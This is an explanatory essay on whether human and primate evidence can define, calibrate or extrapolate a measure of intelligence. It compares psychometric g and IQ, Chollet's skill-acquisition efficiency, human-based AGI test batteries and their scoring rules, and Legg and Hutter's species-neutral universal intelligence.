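# Whether Human and Primate Behaviour Is an Adequate Basis for Measuring Intelligence

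## What the claim says and what a measure of intelligence needs

Intelligence, in the ordinary sense, is the ability to understand, learn and solve many kinds of problems. Psychologists have measured it for more than a century, and nearly all of their measurements come from people. Studies of chimpanzees and other primates provide much less evidence. A common conclusion is that humans and their closest relatives are the only empirical reference points for intelligence, so anyone who wants to define it, or measure it in an octopus or a computer program, must start from them. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much can be concluded from this evidence.

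The claim has no canonical author. It usually appears as a brief premise in works that argue for something else, and its wording varies in ways that matter. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person.) *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) refers to "a sample of one". *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), is more guarded. It says that so far only living things can handle entirely new tasks across a wide range of domains, and it counts humans "and possibly other intelligent species" among them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says only that primates are the natural animals to compare others with because scientists have already studied their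 intelligence extensively.

These statements fall into two groups. The claim that humans are the only *instance* of general intelligence requires a definition that already excludes the other candidates. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think that apes presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling", and ask why apes are not the standard. The claim that humans and other primates are the only *well-measured* cases describes the state of the research and doesn't require deciding which animals have general intelligence. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it establishes less, since a shortage of data about other minds is no evidence about what those minds are like.

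### Three uses of the evidence

Writers use human and primate evidence to define intelligence, to calibrate a scale for it, and to extrapolate to minds that nobody has observed yet.

Hendrycks and colleagues define general intelligence in an AI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They take the abilities to be matched from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Their list has ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and auditory processing. Each counts for 10 percent of the total score, and 100 percent is AGI by definition. GPT-5, a language model released in 2025, scored 57 percent, with the full 10 for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

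A definition of this kind can't be false in the way a measurement can. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) judges definitions by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition replaces a loose everyday concept with an exact one. The new concept should resemble the old one, be exact and simple, and be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state general laws. When zoologists narrowed "fish" to exclude whales, they gave up some resemblance to the everyday word and got a more useful category. So the fair complaint against a human-based definition would be that it stops being fruitful when applied to anything other than humans. Chen makes this complaint about the old definition of intelligence as whatever IQ tests test, which he thinks works well enough for comparing people but not for comparing people with machines.

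Calibration requires less, because a scale needs fixed points but they need not have anything to do with the nature of the thing measured. The Celsius scale took its fixed points from water, and it also works for iron. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, propose something similar for AI. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each of ten faculties. They do not assume that the human list is complete or fully applicable, and write that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines and that machines probably have cognitive processes that people lack.

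A scale of this kind has a ceiling, so two systems that both outperform everyone in the sample get the same score, however far apart they are. The comparison with temperature also makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because physicists have a theory that explains why a thermometer calibrated with water measures the temperature of iron correctly, and nobody has an equivalent theory of intelligence.

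Extrapolation requires the most from the evidence, which has to support predictions about, for instance, how likely intelligence is to evolve or what an intelligence with a different history would be like. AI Impacts gives an example from the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which the line leading to primates may have gone through a very improbable "hard step" after it split from the lines leading to other large-brained animals. Primate data alone cannot show whether it did, because every primate descends from the same lineage. Comparing primates with birds might, but AI Impacts notes that few researchers have made such comparisons in quantitative detail.

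The three uses can succeed or fail independently. Human percentiles could be a useful scale for measuring machines even if the human list of abilities were a poor definition of intelligence. We could also have a satisfactory definition and a reliable scale and still not know how often intelligence arises in the universe. People arguing over the "human standard" often mistake an objection to one use for an objection to all three.

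### From test scores to a general ability

Psychologists call intelligence a construct, meaning an unobserved ability that they infer from what people do and that a test is meant to measure. In humans, scores usually reflect the ability, so the distinction between the two is easier to forget than it is in machines. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) contrasts evaluation by task, which tests whether a system does a given job well, with evaluation by ability, which tests what the system can do or learn to do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did its task superbly, but Hernández-Orallo remarks that one could just as well say that its research team beat Kasparov.

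The main evidence for a general ability behind human test scores goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in six areas, including classics, French and music. Every pair of results correlated positively. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation between classics and French was 0.83, and the weakest, between music and the ability to tell pitches apart, was 0.40. This pattern, in which people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, is called the positive manifold. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* reports that it has since been found in many cultures and populations.

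Factor analysis is a method for finding out whether a few unobserved variables could account for a table of correlations like Spearman's. Suppose that a single factor lies behind all six results. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the predicted correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings:

correlation between tests 1 and 2 = loading of test 1 × loading of test 2

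In Spearman's data the loading is 0.958 for classics and 0.882 for French. Their product is 0.84, and the correlation he observed between the two was 0.83. For music (0.646) and pitch (0.673) the product is 0.43, and the observed correlation was 0.40. Six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within 0.06. The statistical factor that summarises the positive manifold in this way is called *g*, for "general". Larger sets of tests fit a single factor less well, because some tests, such as verbal ones, correlate with each other more strongly than *g* alone predicts. Current models therefore place *g* at the top of a hierarchy, above broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability.

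*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a paper on theories of *g*, reports that *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in intelligence tests, variance being a measure of how widely scores spread. The square of a test's loading is the share of that test's variance associated with *g*. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which draws on a very large British health study, used four tests with loadings of 0.550, 0.626, 0.532 and −0.794. The last is negative because that test is scored by time taken, so a higher score is worse. The squares of the four loadings average 0.40, or 40 percent of the variance.

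A related technique, principal component analysis, gave a figure of 55 percent for the same tests. The two figures differ because a principal component also includes some of the variance that a test shares with no other test. Even four unrelated tests would yield a first component with 25 percent of the variance. Percentages quoted for *g* therefore mean little unless the method is also given.

They are also percentages of the differences *between people*, so they don't mean that *g* makes up half of anyone's mind. Nobody can extract *g* from the scores of one person tested once, because there are no differences between people to analyse. Most psychometric models treat *g* as a real attribute that causes people to score as they do, but it could be no more than a summary of the scores. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes one way the positive manifold could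 arise without any general ability. If any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, their scores will correlate.

*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large sample of people take two different, varied sets of tests, the two *g* factors correlate highly, and so rank people in much the same order. This is good evidence that *g* doesn't depend on one particular choice of tests. But as Chollet points out, intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can do, since a task that everyone fails would give a tester no information about the people taking it. The evidence for the stability of *g* therefore covers only humans taking human tests, and leaves open whether *g* exists in other animals.

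### Why an IQ score is relative

An IQ score also depends on a group. The test's developers first try it on a large sample, the reference population, whose scores give every later score its meaning. They then convert raw scores by a formula:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − mean of the reference population) / standard deviation of the reference population

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically are from the mean. Suppose the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. A raw score of 60 then gives an IQ of 100 + 15 × (60 − 50)/10 = 115. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone with an IQ of 115 has scored higher than about 84 percent of the reference population.

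The same answer sheet gives an IQ of 85 when it is compared with a group whose mean score is 70 and whose standard deviation is the same, though the person has not changed. A two-kilogram stone, by contrast, has the same mass whatever other stones weigh. An IQ is a rank among people, not an amount of anything. For the same reason, an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70. Zero on the scale is six and two-thirds standard deviations below the average person and does not mark an absence of intelligence. If everybody in the reference population had the same raw score, the standard deviation would be zero and IQ could not be calculated, however intelligent they were.

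All of this is acceptable in a test meant to compare people with one another, but it becomes a problem when someone enters the raw score of an ape or a language model into the formula. The resulting number is a position in a population to which the test-taker does not belong.

### When the same score means the same thing

Comparison across populations requires measurement invariance: individuals of equal ability must get the same expected score whichever group they belong to. The standard way to make this precise is to write a test score as

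x = τ + λη + error

Here x is the score and η (eta) is the construct, the ability the tester wants to measure. λ (lambda) is the test's sensitivity, the number of points the score rises for each extra unit of ability. τ (tau) is the baseline, the score expected at η = 0. The error term covers luck and lapses of attention, and averages zero. The two groups have the same expected score at every level of ability only if τ and λ are the same in both.

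Suppose λ is 2 in both groups, but the baseline τ is 20 in group A and 25 in group B, perhaps because the members of group B have practised the question format. A person with an ability of 10 has an expected score of 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 in group A and 25 + 2 × 10 = 45 in group B. A tester who assumes that group A's baseline holds for everyone will calculate the ability of the person in group B as (45 − 20)/2 = 12.5, which is 2.5 too high because the five extra baseline points have been counted as ability.

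A difference in λ, by contrast, creates a false gap that grows with ability, so no fixed correction will remove it. If both baselines are 20 and λ is 2 in one group and 3 in the other, the expected scores are both 20 at an ability of 0, but 40 and 50 at an ability of 10.

Nobody can tell from a single test which of these things has happened, because the same five-point difference between two group averages could reflect either a higher baseline or a real advantage of 2.5 units. Researchers therefore fit the equation to several tests at once and check whether one set of baselines and sensitivities fits both groups. This requires scores from many individuals in each group, which is difficult when one group is a few dozen chimpanzees or a handful of AI models from the same few companies. It also assumes that both groups have some η for the tests to measure.

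Running the test in exactly the same way for everyone makes the procedure repeatable, but it doesn't establish that the items measure the same property in a machine as in a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an analysis of competing definitions of AGI, makes this point about attempts to adapt human test batteries to machines. Invariance can fail even between two generations of people in the same country.

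There are three main views on how to measure intelligence. Chollet thinks humans are the only workable standard, and that an anthropocentric frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". Others want a measure that refers to no species. Hernández-Orallo aims for this with universal psychometrics, as do the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter with universal intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is a single quantity to measure, because they consider every way of weighting tasks into one number arbitrary. The choice between these views depends largely on four disputed points: whether a general ability exists outside humans, how far culture explains human performance, how few independent cases there are, and whether human tests measure the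 same thing when machines take them.

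## The case for using humans as the standard

Chollet makes the fullest argument for a human standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He starts by distinguishing having a skill from being able to acquire one. A person has to learn chess to play it well, and learning it takes general ability. A machine can play well without that ability, because its developers can write the solution into the program or train the machine on so much data that it rarely encounters anything new. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

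### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks. This efficiency is relative to the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the information it receives while learning) and the generalisation difficulty (roughly, how much the test requires beyond the training).

He measures generalisation difficulty by how far a good solution is from the shortest program that fits the training examples. A program might have to label points on a number line, given two examples: −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if the number is above zero", but this rule fails if the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right.

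Leaving out some detail, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Skill is the level the system has to reach, and a task's value is a weight the tester chooses. Chollet defines the other three quantities using the lengths of computer programs. Priors are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the share that new and relevant information supplies during training. It is added up step by step, so a slow learner that needs the same lesson many times uses more of it. Generalisation difficulty is the share that a programmer would still have to write, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that fits the training examples.

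Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.2 of experience and the second needs 0.5. Dividing generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the first and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. A program that contains the whole solution from the start has a generalisation difficulty of zero, so it scores zero however well it performs.

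Nobody can calculate such scores exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and test design, not as the only valid definition of intelligence.

### Why Chollet thinks the scope must be human

The formula gives no result until someone chooses the tasks and their values, and using humans as the standard is one way to make that choice. One reason a choice is needed is the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two problem-solving methods do equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible problem. A method can beat chance on some problems only by making assumptions that fail on others. Chollet accepts that the theorem doesn't rule out an ability suited to all the problems that arise in our universe, since these are a special selection from all possible ones.

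Chollet doubts that human intelligence is fully general, and compares *g*, the general factor found in intelligence tests, with physical fitness. If we gave many people a range of athletic tests, the results would probably all correlate, and a factor analysis would yield a general factor of fitness. But a very fit person couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. Human bodies are general only relative to the places where humans live, and Chollet thinks human minds are limited in a similar way. People can find the shortest route through a small set of points on a map by eye, and they do it well, but when experimenters asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest possible rules. People can also solve packing puzzles in two dimensions and, with more trouble, in three, but they are effectively unable to solve them in four.

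A measure of intelligence therefore has to state its scope. Chollet considers the choice of scope subjective and argues that human-relevant tasks are at present "the only scope that we can meaningfully approach and assess". He concludes that a human frame of reference is necessary, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale.

Chollet's argument depends most on its premise about what we can assess, but he supports that premise least. His own examples count against it. Humans do badly at the longest-route problem and at packing shapes in four dimensions, but they can state both problems exactly and score anyone's answers. He could reply that scoring a task is easier than deciding how much it should count, and that our decisions about what counts will always follow human interests. That is plausible, but it makes the argument about who chooses the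 tasks. It doesn't show that the people choosing must pick tasks humans do well or use human scores as the standard.

In Chollet's formula, the human frame of reference affects the value assigned to each task, the required level of skill and the priors that a tester allows. The ratio of difficulty to priors and experience does not refer to any species, and Chollet sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper limit. His argument therefore gives humans a role in choosing the questions without making human behaviour the definition of intelligence.

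Chollet's case is stronger for direct comparisons between people and machines. He writes that for a fair comparison, both must be able to learn the same tasks and reach the same fixed level of skill, and they should start with similar priors. The tester can then compare how much experience each one needs. He takes the priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that humans are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space. He thinks other primates share most of these assumptions, so what he calls a human frame is partly a primate one. He built ARC, a set of grid puzzles, to require this knowledge but nothing learned later, such as language.

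### A human test battery for AI

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the literature on human testing. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, since they base their whole definition on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. The model has *g* at the top, then broad abilities, then dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering which two things go together. It builds partly on Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skills. Almost all major clinical intelligence tests since the late 1990s have followed the model, openly or implicitly.

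The human standard has a century of test results behind it. AI developers can't revise it to suit their products, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts as an advantage. Narrow tests can also expose a weakness that broader tasks conceal. A language model that stores no new memories can appear to remember last week's work if someone feeds all of that work back in each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and test memory storage separately by asking about an earlier session.

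They published these scores, out of 10 for each domain, in October 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
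| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy out a passage | 3 | 3 |
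| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, with no comparable figure for anything newer.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the battery, which is more than having a college degree. They leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. They acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

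Chollet would object to the list itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he warns against treating a human classification of abilities as a strict template for machines, partly because it may be too anthropocentric. He would also exclude crystallised abilities such as reading and writing, because he thinks a system able to learn efficiently will acquire them anyway. Excluding such abilities makes a large difference to the result. GPT-5 got 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the three domains that Hendrycks and colleagues link most closely to the huge amounts of text used in training. In the other seven domains it got 28 of 70 points (40 percent), while GPT-4 got 9 (13 percent).

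### How much one zero should cost

The total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025) asks in *From Checklists to Clusters* whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this, writing that a system with a total of 90 percent but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. They weighted the domains equally to favour breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

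Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores and changes how they combine. His argument is that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, much as the weakest component can limit a machine. He uses the power mean, a family of averages with one adjustable number, *p*:

power mean = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At *p* = 0 it is undefined, so the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, replaces it. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. The smaller *p* is, the less a high score can make up for a low one. Fourati calculates the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

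| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Average over all *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

(Fourati starts from 58 percent for GPT-5, one point more than the published total.)

GPT-5's score drops from 58 to 24 mainly because it scores zero for memory storage. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth. The tenth root of one millionth is about 0.25. With a perfect score for memory storage, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 62 percent. Replacing that perfect score with the floor multiplies the mean by about 0.25, which gives 16 percent. When *p* is well below zero, the same domain reduces the mean to almost zero, so nearly half of the range of *p* adds very little to the final average.

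As a sensitivity test, Fourati raised the memory storage score from 0 to 30 percent and left the other scores unchanged. The ordinary average rose from 58 to 61, and the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

The choice of floor has a large effect on the score, and the data don't determine what the floor should be. GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 25 instead of 16 with a floor of one ten-thousandth, and about 39 with a floor of one hundredth. Fourati suggests that the floor can represent the smallest ability a test can detect, but nobody has shown that these tests can detect one millionth of an adult's memory.

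The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70 percent for on-the-spot reasoning but zero on one component, adapting to an unstated rule, which makes up a tenth of that domain. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean inside the domain, the score falls from 70 to 19 percent. He concludes that even 24 percent overall is an upper bound. It seems at least as likely that any strict average will approach zero if the tester keeps splitting abilities until some part of each is missing.

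The main difficulty with the penalty is that it applies equally to all ten domains. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an ordinary average of 90 percent, but Fourati's method gives it about 38. A deaf adult who scored zero for auditory processing and close to full marks in everything else would also get below 40 percent, yet nobody would conclude that this person has little general intelligence. Fourati's argument about weak components is convincing for memory, because so much other learning depends on it. To know which zeros matter, though, we would need to know which abilities the others depend on, and the list of domains doesn't include that information.

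Fourati also notes that his totals are close to the models' scores on some hard reasoning benchmarks. For example, GPT-4 scored about 6 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and Fourati's total for it is 7 percent. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated tests are not on the same scale.

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 under every rule that gives either model a meaningful score, so the ranking is much more robust than the percentages. This matches the diagnosis in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the list of domains has an external basis, but the evaluator still chooses the weights, the testing conditions and the rule for combining scores.

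### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of the total by not calculating one. Their list draws on psychology and neuroscience more broadly and has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

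To evaluate an AI system, testers first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using questions that the developers have kept private so that the system can't have seen the answers. They then test the adult sample. Finally, they work out the system's percentile for each faculty and estimate the uncertainty, since the system can give very different answers to the same question on different runs.

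Burnell and colleagues give several reasons for using humans as the reference. Scientists have studied human cognition for decades through experiments, brain imaging and work with patients, so researchers can draw on tested theory. A system that matched every human cognitive ability would be a historic milestone and have many practical uses. A system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. None of these reasons depends on humans being the only possible kind of general intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-author, also helped devise the best-known measure that refers to no species, so he apparently considers the two approaches compatible.

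Both teams started from research on humans but produced different lists, so that research alone isn't enough to decide which list is right. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues want to measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues also include metacognition and attention, which are not among the other list's ten domains. They treat memory as one faculty, because the division into short-term and long-term memory describes mechanisms of the human brain that may be irrelevant to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory three domains and 30 percent of the total. If we merge those three into one and weight the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to 65 percent.

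Percentiles are easier to interpret than a total, though they can also mislead. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The real share is larger because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in the others, but a system that met this standard would still be more evenly capable than a typical human.

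Burnell and colleagues admit several limits. Some AI abilities have no human counterpart, such as perceiving with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Language models also take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, so they propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. A system that can search the internet may answer a history question without remembering anything, so they want the people in the baseline sample to have the same tools as the machine. They also say that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects performance in real work.

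Most of the measuring has yet to be done. The example profiles in the framework paper describe three hypothetical systems. When Burnell and colleagues announced the paper in March 2026, Google DeepMind opened a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties where good tests were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Is the standard parochial?

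Critics can object that this approach treats one species' intelligence as the only kind. An octopus would do badly on almost every task in the table above, and so might a machine that solved problems no human could understand. Chollet partly agrees, writing in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that people have a poor record of recognising intelligence in other cultures and in animals, and tend to notice it only when it looks like their own.

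Defenders of the human standard reply that they aren't trying to rank all possible minds. Chollet says that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and have value, but that his proposal concerns a specifically human-like form. Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition is about human-level AI and distinguish it from definitions based on economic value. Burnell and colleagues present their list as a starting point that they expect to revise as machines develop abilities that don't fit it.

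This is a good reply for calibration. Anyone who wants to know how a system compares with people has to measure people, so it is no objection that the resulting scale is human. The human frame is necessary in the sense that the question is about humans.

This reply sets other kinds of mind aside, so it defends a definition only if the definition does the same. "Human-level AI" is a reasonable name for what Hendrycks and colleagues measure. But they also call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, and they present the score as progress towards general intelligence as such. The reply doesn't support that wider claim.

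For the same reason, the human standard doesn't help with extrapolation. We can learn from a percentile among human adults that a system reasons better and remembers less than most of them, but not how often evolution produces intelligence or which of the ten abilities an intelligence with a different history would have.

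## The case for a measure that refers to no species

An IQ score places a person within a human population. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that nothing equivalent exists for machines, because some machines can outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the whole distribution shifts as technology advances. They want one scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. Separate tests for each kind of subject would not allow comparisons between them. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) call standard intelligence tests "clearly inappropriate" for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. They propose defining intelligence mathematically, without mentioning any species, and then looking for practical tests.

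### From psychologists' definitions to a formula

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists. One is "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and another is the ability of an organism to solve new problems. In all ten, an individual deals with an environment and can do better or worse at reaching a goal. Most also stress learning, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know the environment in advance. From this they drew the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

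They deliberately left out any list of abilities. In their view, reasoning and planning are ways of achieving goals, and intelligence is the effect of having these abilities. Other capacities, including some that humans lack, could produce the same effect.

To make the definition exact, Legg and Hutter used the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter chose rewards for the same reason that animal trainers use them. A trainer who can't explain a task to a dog can still reward it for doing the right thing. The drawback is that a subject may score low only because it never worked out what the task was.

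In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who learns will notice after several rounds and switch to guessing zero or two.

The formula for universal intelligence adds up an agent's results over all such environments:

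Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in the light of everything that has happened so far. It could describe a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward can't exceed 1.
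- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter call this the reference machine.

The weight of an environment μ is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty, because an extremely complex environment could give full reward whatever the agent does.

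Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An agent never knows for certain which environment it is in, and many hypotheses will fit what it has seen. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but it gives 58 for the fifth. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for expecting 10.

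Unequal weights also allow a reply to the No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet partly relies on when he rejects any absolute scale of intelligence. The theorem concerns an average in which every problem counts equally, so it doesn't apply to this weighted sum. But this reply works only because someone has chosen the weights.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers, which pretends that only three environments exist.

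| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.256. Agent B's is 0.3/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.216. B does far better in two of the three environments, but A wins because it does well in the simplest one.

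Legg and Hutter used the formula to compare some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it does well only at chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic program that records which actions have brought rewards scores higher than both, and it improves further if it looks back over more of its history or plans more than one step ahead. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an agent Hutter devised that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

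### How much of the human basis remains

Legg and Hutter write that universal intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric". Yet they started from ten definitions written by psychologists who studied people, and selected them because the definitions took a similar perspective. Even their argument for Occam's razor draws on human tests. Intelligence tests mark 10 as the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8, and Legg and Hutter take this as evidence that people regard preferring the simple answer as intelligent.

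However, the origin of a concept doesn't determine what it measures. People first got the idea of heat from their own skin, but a thermometer reading doesn't depend on skin. The formula for Υ doesn't include human performance or guarantee humans a particular place on the scale. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. A definition that sets a well-educated adult at 100 percent could not produce that result.

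The reasons for calling Υ "intelligence" therefore still depend on the human basis. Legg and Hutter argue that they formalised a mainstream informal definition step by step, so the result is valid if that definition is reasonable. They also show that Υ ranks simple agents in the order we would expect. Both arguments rely on what people already mean by the word. This seems unavoidable, and Carnap's criteria for definitions allow for it, since a new concept should resemble the old one. But it means the formula can't prove that the psychologists' concept was the right one to generalise.

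### Dependence on the reference machine

The complexities in the example above depend on the reference machine, much as the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a different machine gives the same three environments complexities of 5, 3 and 2 bits. The agents behave as before and receive the same rewards, but A's score falls to 0.9/32 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/4 = 0.103 and B's rises to 0.3/32 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/4 = 0.347, so B now ranks as more intelligent. A change of units, such as from feet to metres, can't change which of two people is taller.

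Any universal machine can run another's programs with the help of a translating program, so complexities on the two machines differ by at most the length of the translator. In the example, the largest difference is 3 bits, which changes a weight by a factor of eight. A translator of 100 bits would be tiny by the standards of ordinary software but would still allow a weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

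For a program that only predicts a sequence, the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run, because changing it changes the number of wrong predictions by no more than a constant. The choice matters more for an agent, because its own actions determine what it sees. If it never tries something, it may never find out that it was wrong about it.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this fact to show how bad a choice of weights can be. They took an arbitrary computable policy (a rule for choosing actions) and constructed an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then chose the weights so that this environment dominates the agent's expectations. A prior is the set of weights an agent starts with, and they called this one a dogmatic prior.

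Suppose the agent begins 99 percent sure that any disobedience will bring permanent punishment. As long as it obeys, the punishing environment looks exactly like the normal one, so nothing it observes can reduce that 99 percent. Disobeying has an expected value of at most about 0.01, so the agent will obey whenever obeying has a higher one. With such a prior, AIXI could keep predicting only one bit in three correctly, when random guessing would get half right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to other classes of environment.

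*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that the agent breaks out only when it expects very little from obeying, because it then has little to lose.

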